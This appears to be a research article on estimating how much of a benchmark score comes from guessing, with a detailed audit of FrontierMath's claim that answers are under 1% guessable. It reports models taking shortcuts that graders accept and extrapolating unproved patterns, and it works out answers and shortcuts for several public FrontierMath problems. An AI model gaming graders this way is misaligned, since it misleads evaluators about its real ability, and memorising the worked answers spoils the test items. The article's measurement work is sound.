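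Later runs are also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of the 100 questions 20 times. It never solved 56 of them, and it solved another 20 between one and four times. If it always gave an answer and had a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, it would be right at least once on about 14 of these 76 questions. The expected number is lower in practice, because it gave no answer in about a third of its runs. Some of the correct answers to the 20 rarely solved questions could therefore be guesses, but they could also be solutions that the model rarely completes.

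A direct test would be to collect a guesser's ten most likely answers to each question, without letting it write out any working, and count how many questions have the correct answer among the ten. Questions with very few possible answers would probably turn out to be guessable.

### Controls for solving, recall and weakness

A guesser may solve some questions despite its budget. To detect this, a tester can mix in control questions that take about as much work as the real ones but have answers too varied to guess, so correct answers to them must come from solving. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of random arithmetic questions correctly under a limit of a few words, which shows that such a limit doesn't stop a strong model from calculating. When the guesser sees only the answer options, the tester can instead ask it to reconstruct the missing question, as Balepur and colleagues did.

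Controlling for recall requires a different method, and the simplest is to use a guessing model that predates the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues chose a base model released about nine months before their X-ray questions. Ovcharov used GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the Ukrainian exam appeared online. It scored only 1.2 points above what its preference for certain answer positions would earn. But GPT-4o is also a weaker model, so its score could be low because it hadn't seen the exam or because it is less capable.

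Ovcharov's other test, which is more informative, hides one wrong option and asks the model to reproduce it. The examiners invented these options, so a model can't work out the exact wording from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of them almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. Neither model was better at picking the right answer from the options on those questions than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain their scores. Ovcharov didn't run this test on GPT-5.6, the highest scorer.

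Finally, a low score may only mean that the guesser is too weak. In Ovcharov's first set of 12 other models, ten scored at most 1.5 points above what their position habits alone would earn. Someone who had tested the filtered exam with any of those ten would have thought it nearly free of cues. A tester can check a guesser by adding a known cue, such as the code words of Feng and colleagues, to some questions and confirming that the guesser learns to use it. Passing this check shows only that the guesser can find that kind of cue, so the tester should also try stronger models.

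### When is a strong guesser just a solver?

A model that finds supposedly unguessable answers may be doing the mathematics rather than guessing. Evidence in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that the two abilities are hard to separate. The study found that models took shortcuts on science and mathematics benchmarks at rates from 16% on PHYBench, a physics test, to 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they failed to solve a problem properly, but stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to produce answers that the grader accepted. If better solvers are also better guessers, a strong model's high score could come from either ability.

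Limiting the number of tokens a model can use helps to separate guesses from solutions, because a guess usually takes less work. Suppose a model gets 3% of answers right with 16 tokens, 3% with 200 and 40% with 20,000. The first two scores are a better estimate of its guess rate than the third. This method works best on problems with many dependent steps, which a model can't solve without writing out its work.

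Changing the numbers in each problem gives a second way to tell guesses from solutions. Suppose a model solves a share s of the problems and gets every version of those right. On the rest it guesses, with the same chance g on each version, independently. Let a be the share of answers it gets right on a single version, and b the share of problems where it gets two versions right. Then

a = s + (1 − s)g and b = s + (1 − s)g²,

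which gives

g = (a − b)/(1 − a).

If a model answers 12% of the questions correctly in each version and 10% correctly in both, g is 0.02/0.88, or about 2.3%, and s is about 10%. The model would then have solved, not guessed, most of the questions it got right.

The estimate is too high if the model sometimes makes mistakes on problems it can solve, because the formula counts a solution that fails on one version as a guess. It is too low if a guess is correct on both versions, either because the answer stays the same or because the model extends a pattern it hasn't proved. Combining changed numbers with a tight budget reduces the first error, since few real solutions fit within the budget, but not the second.

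The objection is correct about problems that a model gets right in every version with almost no budget, provided the answers change between versions and no simple pattern predicts them. Such problems are easy for that model, so its success on them shouldn't count towards the guess rate.

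## How many attempts it takes to confirm a low guess rate

A guesser that misses 50 times in a row could still have a guess rate of several percent. With a true rate of 2%, it would miss all 50 about 36% of the time. Confirming a rate under 1% takes about 300 misses in a row, and the conclusion they support depends on how the tester spreads the attempts over the questions.

### The limit after a run of misses

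Suppose a guesser has the same chance g of being right on each of n independent attempts. It misses every time with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on g is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − g)ⁿ = 0.05, so g = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would produce n straight misses less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − g) is close to −g when g is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that no patient has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small trials. If seven patients take a treatment and none loses hearing, a doctor can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

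For a limit of 1%, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 misses. The usual standard error isn't useful here because it is zero when there are no hits.

A guesser with a rate well under 1% can still fail this test with one lucky hit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula as a stopping rule and calculates that a process with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A tester can allow a few hits, but then needs more attempts and has to set both the hit limit and the number of attempts in advance.

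| Hits allowed | Attempts needed to show a rate under 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

### Every item or only the average

The tester can't infer one item's guess rate from misses on another, so certifying every item in a benchmark of 295 problems takes 295 × 299 = 88,205 attempts, all of which must miss. Even if every item had a guess rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit, the tester should expect about nine hits, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 7,000. A realistic plan would include extra attempts for items with a hit.

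A tester might instead publish a list of the items that passed. Each item with a true rate of 1% then has a 5% chance of getting onto the list by luck. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake across the list below 5% takes 864 misses per item, or about 255,000 in total.

Confirming that the mean guess rate is low takes far fewer attempts. If the tester picks an item at random for each attempt, the chance of a hit equals the mean guess rate, so 299 misses in a row are enough to put the upper limit on the mean below 1%. But about 107 of the 295 items would never be picked, so it makes more sense to attempt each item once. If all 295 attempts miss, the upper limit is 1.01%.

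The worst item's guess rate can still be high when the mean is low. If 2% of the items have a 50% guess rate and the rest can't be guessed, the mean is 1%. In general, if the mean is m, the share of items with a guess rate of t or more is at most m/t. With 295 items and a mean below 1%, the guess rates add up to less than 2.95. So there could be at most two items that the guesser always gets right, five that it gets right half the time, or 29 that it gets right one time in ten.

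Spreading the attempts across many questions matters even more if the tester wants to draw conclusions about future questions from the same source. Suppose 2% of questions from that source have a 50% guess rate and the rest have a rate of zero. With one attempt at each of 300 questions, the chance of no correct guesses is 4.9%. With ten attempts at each of 30 questions, it is 55%, mostly because the 30 will often include no guessable question.

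Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. For M items with N attempts each, the variance of the measured mean is

(τ² + v/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true rates across items and v is the average of gᵢ(1 − gᵢ). More attempts per item shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts each, treating the 400 results as independent made the standard error 2.9 times too small. The first term disappears if the tester cares only about the items in the benchmark and attempts all of them.

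### Repeated samples and distinct guesses

If a model submits the same wrong answer 100 times, the samples rule out only one value, so they provide almost no evidence about how guessable the item is. This is true even if the samples are independent draws from the model's distribution of answers. They do show that this particular model rarely gives the right answer.

Current models often repeat their answers. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six models about 200 times each for six random numbers from 1 to 49. There are 14 million possible tickets, but each model produced only 8 to 93 different ones. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 8, and one ticket made up 101 of its 200 answers. Żatuchin didn't rule out that some providers returned stored answers, which would exaggerate the repetition.

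If a model were equally repetitive on an AIME problem, 200 attempts would cover 8 of the 1,000 allowed answers, or 0.8%, while 200 different answers would cover 20%. No one has shown that models repeat their mathematical guesses this much, but some models have repeated wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked three mid-sized models each question ten times. On 10% to 29% of the questions, depending on the model and its settings, at least nine of the ten answers were the same wrong option.

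A tester should count distinct answers rather than attempts, because a model can repeat the same guess many times. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Banning every answer already given would therefore force new guesses.

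Asking for a list in one call may work even better. Jang and colleagues also gave models a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured how far the answers were from it on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1. The distance averaged 0.52 with separate calls and 0.03 with a single call for a list of examples.

With an open-weight model, the tester may not need to sample. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculates the exact probability that a model gives each number. A tester could do the same for the correct answer to each item if the model has to answer immediately. That would replace 88,205 attempts with 295 calculations, plus a few more for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. The paper recommends checking the calculations against some real samples, because a mistake in how the software splits numbers into tokens can produce wrong probabilities that look plausible.

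### How guesses build up over attempts

Lucky hits add up in pass@N scores. If each attempt has a chance g of a lucky hit, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − g)ᴺ.

At a guess rate of g = 1%, the chance of at least one correct guess is 27.5% after 32 independent attempts and 63% after 100. Anyone interpreting Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath has to allow for such lucky guesses.

The formula applies to one item at a time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a benchmark's average rises more slowly with more attempts when success rates differ between items. The table compares three benchmarks, each with a mean guess rate of 1%.

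| Attempts per item | Every item at 1% | A tenth of items at 10%, the rest at 0 | 2% of items at 50%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

A model that always repeats its first answer gains nothing from extra attempts, so its hits would stay at 1% throughout.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found an extreme case of correct guesses building up over repeated attempts. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a seven-billion-parameter model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing uniformly at random among the 30 answers would give a 95% chance of getting a given problem right within 89 attempts, so the perfect score is no evidence of reasoning.

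One response is to limit the number of attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32. But 32 attempts is too many for a hard benchmark if every item has a 1% guess rate, because guessing alone would score 27.5%.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem only if at least a share τ of the attempts is correct. Someone who guesses evenly among 30 answers is right 3.3% of the time and would almost never reach a threshold of 20%. On five kinds of harder problems, the same model met the 20% threshold for 14.9% of problems and the 80% threshold for only 1.1%. The measure works well against varied guesses but not against fixed ones, since a model that always answers "2" passes any threshold on every problem whose answer is 2.

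### Correcting a score for guessing

Once a tester has a guess rate, it is easy to estimate how much of a score comes from solving. Let s be the score, c the share of problems the model solves, and g its chance of guessing correctly on the others. Then

s = c + (1 − c)g, so c = (s − g)/(1 − g).

With g = 1%, a score of 2% gives c = 0.01/0.99 = 1.0%, so about half of the correct answers are guesses. A score of 90% gives c = 0.89/0.99 = 89.9%, so guessing adds only 0.1 percentage points. A guess rate of 1% therefore matters a lot for the first models to make progress on a hard benchmark and hardly at all for later ones.

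Chance also matters at low scores. A score of 2% on 295 problems means six correct answers. A model that solved nothing but had a 1% chance of guessing each answer correctly would get six or more right about 8% of the time.

The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The model guesses whenever it can't solve a problem. If it leaves blanks, the correction subtracts too much.
- It never makes a slip on a problem it can solve.
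- The guess rate describes this model on the problems it fails to solve. A rate measured with a different guesser, or averaged over all the problems, may be too high or too low.
- The score and the guess rate allow the same number of attempts.

Pass@N scores are hard to correct for guessing because the tester has to know how the guess rate varies between items. Suppose a model answers 40% of items correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and the mean guess rate for one attempt is 1%. If every item has that rate, 32 guesses at an item include a correct one 27.5% of the time, and the corrected score is 17%. If 2% of items have a 50% rate and the rest can't be guessed, the corrected score is 39%.

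Some recent benchmarks apply this correction with a nominal chance rate. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests understanding of audiovisual art, sets g to 1/K for a question with K options. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical rules, does the same for questions with fixed options but sets g to zero for numeric and free-text answers. Zero is often close enough, but the constant guess "2" on the MATH training problems showed that it isn't always.

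### Guessing as a fitted parameter

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates guessing from ordinary test results without running a guesser. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. The three-parameter version adds a guessing parameter, written here as γ:

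P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When ability is very low, the fraction is close to zero, so the chance of a correct answer is close to γ. The formula has the same form as the score correction, with the fraction in place of the share solved.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of this model called PSN-IRT to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. One neural network estimates each language model's ability, and another estimates each item's properties. The published values come from a version with a fourth parameter, which allows for even the best language models sometimes failing.

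| Benchmark | What the model has to give | Mean fitted guessing | Nominal chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | One of about four options | 26.2% | About 25% |
| MMLU | One of four options | 23.8% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | One of four options | 15.2% | 25% |
| HumanEval | A working program | 15.7% | Close to 0 |
| GSM8K | A number | 14.9% | Close to 0 |
| MATH | A number or formula | 6.7% | Close to 0 |

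Some of these values can't be guess rates in the ordinary sense. HumanEval asks for a program that passes a set of tests, and nobody could produce one by luck 15.7% of the time. More likely, weak models can solve some of the items or have memorized the solutions. Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high values as a sign that models may have trained on the answers. One example is a psychology question with a fitted value of 75%, whose text is available online.

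The main problem is that γ describes a test-taker with almost no ability, and the study had few of those. Only four of the 12 models were chosen to be weak, and each item has 12 right-or-wrong results from which to estimate four parameters. If the weakest models get an item right 30% of the time, a guessing parameter of 25% with a small chance of solving the item fits as well as a guessing parameter of zero with a 30% chance of solving it. Only results from even weaker models could distinguish these two explanations.

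The study's comparisons suggest that the data contain little information about guessing. The three-parameter version predicted 79.65% of held-out results correctly, compared with 79.48% for a version with only a difficulty for each item and no guessing parameter. The fitted values are fairly stable, since refitting on random subsets of the items gave guessing parameters that correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with the originals. But those fits used the same 12 models, so they would repeat any error caused by having too few weak models.

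A fitted parameter also doesn't specify the guesser, the information available to it, or its budget. It is more useful for finding suspicious items, which a tester can then check with a real guesser.

### Consistency when the options change

Another way to infer guessing is to ask the same question in several forms and see whether the model keeps getting it right. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) makes 26 versions of each five-option question by shuffling the options, replacing a wrong option with "none of the above", or cutting the list to two or three options that include the correct one.

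According to the description of these changes, ten versions have five options, eight have three and eight have two. A model that guessed blindly on each version would get a third of them right on average, but its chance of getting all 26 right would be about 1 in 16 trillion.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, MedLlama3 scored 74% on the original questions but got every version right on only 18%. GPT-4o fell much less, from 85% to 73%. The gap between the two models is informative, but MedLlama3's 56-point drop doesn't mean it guessed 56% of the answers, because slips also lower the share of questions with every version right, as in the tests with changed numbers. If a model that knows the answer has an independent 5% chance of slipping on each version, it gets all 26 right only 26% of the time.

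Consistent answers can also be guesses. A model that always picks the longest option will choose correctly in nearly every version if the correct option is the longest. The method detects only guesses that vary from one version to the next. Pinhanez and colleagues' results show how often models repeat the same answer even when it is wrong.

Cavalin and colleagues combine the two scores by multiplying the original accuracy by 1 minus the drop, which gives 32% for MedLlama3 and 74% for GPT-4o. This combined score doesn't estimate how much a model knows. A blind guesser on five-option questions would start at 20%, fall to almost zero and score 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%, whereas the ordinary correction for guessing would give it zero.

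## Checking FrontierMath's claim of under 1%

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built it with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A program checks only the final answer.

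In their November 2024 announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues call the problems "guessproof", with "less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without the mathematical work". They base this on the form of the answers, which are large numbers or complex objects such as matrices and symbolic expressions. Reviewers also checked that shortcuts and pattern matching "generally" couldn't replace real understanding. The 1% is therefore a standard that the reviewers tried to enforce, not a measurement. The announcement doesn't mention any attempt to test the figure by guessing answers.

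### What the 1% could mean

The claim could apply to each problem or to the average across problems. The wording suggests each problem, which is a much stronger claim, because the average could be under 1% even if a guesser always got a couple of problems right.

The claim also doesn't specify what the guesser knows. It is almost certainly true for a guesser that sees only the answer format. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that answers in that tier had to be exact numbers of at least about 20 digits. Some answers in the lower tiers are much shorter. One public problem asks for a prime that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and the answer is 9811. There are about 177 such four-digit primes, so someone who knew the length of the answer would have a 0.6% chance of guessing it. The claim is harder to meet if the guesser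 can read the question and run programs, and the reviewers' concern with shortcuts suggests that they had such a guesser in mind.

A model submits one answer per run, but Epoch AI sometimes does dozens of runs, which gives the model many more chances to guess correctly.

The test conditions encourage models to guess. The prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero. It specifies the type of answer, such as an integer, and requires a Python function that returns it. The function may run for 30 seconds, so a model can submit an algorithm that it has never run at full size or proved correct.

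### From 2% to 90%

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models on FrontierMath, and none scored above 2%. A guess rate of 1% could therefore have accounted for half of the best score. But the scores include lucky guesses, so none of these models can have guessed correctly on more than 2% of the problems, even with Python available.

Current models score far higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 when the corrected benchmark came out in June 2026. Yang-Hui He says OpenAI's newest models were slightly above 90% on Tier 4 by the autumn. At scores this high, a 1% guess rate makes almost no difference, so the claim now matters mainly for interpreting older scores and judging whether other benchmarks should copy the design.

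### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems then in Tiers 1 to 3. The aim was to find out how many problems the model could solve with enough attempts. Epoch AI assumed, without testing it, that random guessing scores about 0%, but the data from these runs can be used to test that assumption.

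If every unsolved problem had a 1% guess rate, each doubling of the runs would add more correct guesses than the previous doubling, because it adds twice as many attempts. The last column below gives the expected number.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Added by the last doubling | Expected from 1% luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | – | – |
| 2 | 101 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 114 | 13 | 4 |
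| 8 | 123 | 9 | 7 |
| 16 | 130 | 7 | 13 |
| 32 | 134 | 4 | 24 |

The number of newly solved problems fell with each doubling of the runs. Going from 16 to 32 runs added four problems, while a 1% guess rate per run on each of the 160 still unsolved would have added about 24. Even if all four were lucky guesses, a uniform guess rate would be about 0.16% per run, with a 95% upper limit of 0.37%.

A comparison with other models gives a tighter limit. Epoch AI had collected 95 runs of other models, and 126 of the 290 problems had no correct answer in any of them. GPT-5 solved one of these 126 in its 32 runs. If it had a 1% chance of guessing each problem on each run, it would be expected to solve about 35. With one success, the 95% upper limit on the guessing rate is about 0.12%.

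ChatGPT Agent's results are less reassuring. Of the 139 problems that no other model had solved, it solved 14 in 16 runs. If all 14 were guesses, the uniform guess rate would be about 0.7%, with an upper limit just over 1%. Epoch AI attributes the 14 to web search, which only this model had. That is plausible, because some of the problems require adapting obscure published results, but this model's record alone doesn't rule out a 1% guess rate.

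Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems picked at random from those no model had solved. All 1,000 attempts failed, which puts the upper limit on the average guess rate for these ten at 0.3%. Each problem had only 100 attempts, so the limit for any one of them is about 3%. The ten are also weak evidence about the rest. If 31 of the 125 unsolved problems could be guessed within 100 attempts, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

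These calculations have three further limits:

- GPT-5 was trying to solve the problems. A model that was trying to guess might have done better.
- It may have repeated its wrong answers, which would make the misses weaker evidence.
- The most guessable problems would no longer be among the unsolved ones. A problem with a 20% guess rate has a 99.9% chance of at least one correct answer in 32 runs, so it would almost certainly count as solved.

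The third is the most serious. The data are good evidence that lucky guesses were rare on the problems that models found hardest, but hardly any evidence about the 134 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly at least once.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Many of the misses may have come from errors in the problems rather than from the guesser. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After human checks, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350.

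A model that finds the true answer gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong, so faulty problems were probably concentrated among the unsolved ones. Tiers 1 to 3 had 128 faulty problems, and as of October 2025 no model had solved 125 of the private problems in those tiers. The two groups may overlap heavily, though they aren't necessarily the same.

These errors considerably weaken the October results. If they were spread evenly across the benchmark, about four of the ten problems with 100 extra attempts were faulty. The upper limit on the guess rate, based on the other 600 attempts, would then be 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If eight of the ten were faulty, the limit would be 1.5%. The evidence from doubling the runs from 16 to 32 has the same weakness. If only 60 of the 160 unsolved problems had correct answers on file, a 1% guess rate would have added about nine hits instead of 24, and four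 or fewer would occur about one time in 20.

Repeating the experiment on the corrected problems would fix this, but it would need an older model, because Claude Fable 5 solves so many of the problems that few would be left to test.

### How much to trust the reviewers

The errors are also a reason to trust the original review less. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. If 42% of that sample had errors, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the errors. This is a rough comparison, because the benchmark grew and changed between the two reviews, but those changes seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

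An error in a solution doesn't make the answer easy to guess. Reviewers can check in seconds that an answer has 12 digits, and there is little reason to doubt that they did this well. But finding a shortcut is harder than finding an error, because the error is on the page, while the reviewer has to invent the shortcut. Reviewers who missed most of the errors probably missed some shortcuts too. Their approval is good evidence that the answers are hard to guess without reading the question, but weak evidence that they are hard to guess after reading it.

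One of the errors provides evidence that models were not guessing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a public problem whose statement contained a mistake. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as stated but didn't match the grader's answer. Several models wouldn't arrive at the same 12-digit number by luck. They could have used the same shortcut, but that shortcut would have to give the exact answer.

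### Estimating a density of primes

The public problems make it possible to test particular shortcuts. The hardest of the five in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* concerns the powers of 2 and 3. For a prime p, the order of 2 is the smallest k for which 2ᵏ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For p = 11, the order of 2 is 10 and the order of 3 is 5. The problem asks, in effect, for the share d of primes for which 2 has the larger order. The required answer is ⌊10⁷·d⌋, the first seven decimal places of d written as a whole number. (The full statement includes a technical parameter that avoids reliance on an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.)

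A guesser can estimate d by testing many primes. If the primes behave like independent random draws, the standard error after N primes is about 0.5/√N. The table gives the chance that the estimate has all seven digits right.

| Primes tested | Standard error of d | Chance of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.00009 | 0.04% |
| 455 million (all primes below 10 billion) | 0.00002 | 0.17% |
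| 16 billion | 0.000004 | 1% |
| 400 trillion | 0.000000025 | 80% |

At a million primes per second, a 30-second Python call covers 30 million primes and typically gets three or four digits right. Reaching a 1% chance of getting seven digits right would take about four and a half hours, and reaching an 80% chance would take almost 13 years on one processor. The seven-digit requirement therefore works as intended against simple sampling.

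Guessing a formula is a much greater threat to the under-1% claim than sampling. The published solution describes an "obvious guess" for the density, which treats the conditions at different primes as independent. For example, it assumes that whether 2 is a fifth power modulo p doesn't affect whether it is a seventh power. The guess is wrong only in the factors for the primes 2 and 3.

If independence held, the ratio of p − 1 to the order of 2 would be divisible by 4 but not by 8 for 3/32 of primes, or 9.4%. The true share is 1/16, or 6.25%. A small experiment can reveal this difference, since a sample of 1,000 primes has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A guesser could then adjust the formula until it matched the data and calculate as many digits as needed.

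Under the strict definition, this is a guess, because the guesser hasn't proved that the adjusted formula is correct. The published solution needs a lemma showing there are no other exceptions, and it bounds the error from cutting off an infinite sum. Under the lenient definition, it isn't a guess, because the guesser has done most of the mathematical work by finding the right structure, noticing where the simple version fails and repairing it. I think it would be unfair to count this against the 1% claim, though you also can't tell from the final answer whether a model knew why the formula was true.

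### Shortcuts in three other public problems

A long answer can be easy to find if it depends on a single idea. One problem asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the equation p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three factors, not all of them linear. The polynomial must also be odd and monic, with real coefficients and a linear coefficient of −19. The answer is p(19), a 25-digit number. Chebyshev polynomials are a standard family with this splitting property, and the usual monic version of degree 19 has exactly the required linear coefficient. A guesser who tries it gets all 25 digits right and skips the hard part of the solution, proving that no other polynomial works.

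On the problem whose answer is 9811, one shortcut fails and another works. The problem gives a sequence that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues by a rule with very large coefficients. The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. This requires, among other things, that the terms' remainders on division by p repeat with a period that is a power of p. A quick check of these remainders wrongly suggests p = 11. The remainders on division by 11 run from 0 to 10 and start again, but those on division by 121 do not repeat with a period that is a power of 11.

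The successful shortcut is to assume that all four roots of the sequence's characteristic polynomial equal 1 modulo p. Then p must divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621, and the only prime that divides both is 9811. Computing their greatest common divisor gives the answer, but a proof still has to rule out every smaller prime.

The easiest of the five problems asks for the number of points on a curve over a finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. The counts for 5, 25 and 125 elements are 6, 26 and 126, so 5ⁿ + 1 is the natural guess. It holds up to n = 5 but fails at n = 6, where the count is 5⁶ + 6 × 5³ + 1. Someone who computed that case and copied its form would get

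5¹⁸ + 6 × 5⁹ + 1 = 3,814,708,984,376,

which is correct. The same method would fail for n = 12, where the middle term has a minus sign. Changing 18 to 12 would therefore expose this guess. Again, theory turns the small cases into a solution, because for this curve the first three counts determine all the others.

These shortcuts come from studying the published solutions, so they don't establish a guess rate. They do show that the claim depends on what "the mathematical work" includes. If it includes a proof, a well-informed guesser could probably exceed 1% on several of the five problems. If it only means finding the main idea, most of these shortcuts already include that work.

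### What mathematicians saw in the solutions

Some comments on the private problems support the claim, and others cast doubt on it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician on the benchmark, made the most critical one soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes him as saying that about 40% of the problems models had solved were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Most of the Tier 3 solutions and many of those in Tier 2 came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding".

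If "most" means half and "many" means a third, shortcuts would account for about 22% of the solved problems, or over 5% of the whole benchmark for a model that scored 25%. That would exceed the claimed limit of 1% if heuristic shortcuts count as guesses. *Second Thoughts* asked Glazer what the phrase meant but had received no reply. The phrase could cover anything from a pattern in three small cases to the repaired density formula.

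Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives another example. On a variant of a public problem, Deep Think sometimes recalled the relevant formula from the literature. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by computing small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI notes that this problem was easier than those in the benchmark, which are supposed to resist such extrapolation. On one Tier 4 problem that no other developer's model had solved, Deep Think used the same approach that the problem's author, Jonathan Novak, had in mind.

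The same evaluation shows that a model can give a correct short answer without correct reasoning. A 2024 olympiad problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to cross a board with hidden monsters, and the answer is 3. Deep Think gave this answer in four of ten tries, with completely wrong reasoning each time. The problem was public before the model's training data ended, so the model may have remembered the answer rather than guessed it. In either case, FrontierMath's preference for large answers would have excluded this problem.

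Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* gives the most detailed account. It examines 11 runs on a Tier 4 problem that Naskręcki wrote. The answer is a large integer, and the official solution has seven steps. One run completed all seven and submitted a correct program. Five others submitted programs that gave wrong answers.

The remaining five runs ended in something close to a guess. Two answered zero. Three extrapolated from small cases and gave answers that were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high. The model could estimate the size of the answer quite well but was still far from matching it exactly. The similar errors suggest that the three runs used the same faulty estimate, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated guesses would.

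The output of the successful run included the phrase "our best guess" for its answer, but Naskręcki gave the solution full marks. The word "guess" in a model's output is therefore a poor basis for classifying an answer. The problem was probably the one that Epoch AI says GPT-5.4 was the first model to solve, in one of ten extra runs. On a different problem, GPT-5.4 Pro used a 2011 preprint, which was within the rules because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that models may look up papers.

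A contest with human teams offers a further check. Epoch AI gave 23 problems to eight teams of mathematics students and experts. Between them, the teams solved eight problems. The model o4-mini solved five, all among those eight. If its five successes had fallen on random problems, the chance that all five would be among the eight would be 56 in 33,649, or about 0.2%. The model clearly did better on problems that people could also solve. But the easiest problems to solve may also be the easiest to guess, and Epoch AI asked in the same report whether models were "simply guessing".

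Arkoudas and Batzoglou mention guessproof answers as one way benchmark makers try to prevent guessing. A model is very unlikely to hit on a long answer by blind luck, but it can still reach one by extending a pattern or trusting an unproved formula.

### An audit that keeps the problems private

Epoch AI's newer benchmark avoids the problem of guessing by asking for proofs. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, it contains 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, written in the proof-checking language Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an accepted proof as definitive. The older problems have only final answers on file, so someone would have to test whether those answers can be guessed.

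An outsider could start with the 12 public problems. Their solutions have long been online, so the outsider should change the numbers, for example by asking for a polynomial of degree 23 or a count over 5¹² elements. If a guesser succeeded on several versions of a problem, that would prove that this kind of problem is guessable. Failure would prove much less, because even if none of the 12 were guessable, up to 22% of similar problems could be.

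Only Epoch AI can test the other 326 problems, but an outside group could design the test by writing the guessers as programs, which Epoch AI could run without revealing the problems. Epoch AI has taken similar precautions before, when it chose a particular hosting company for one model's evaluation for data security reasons.

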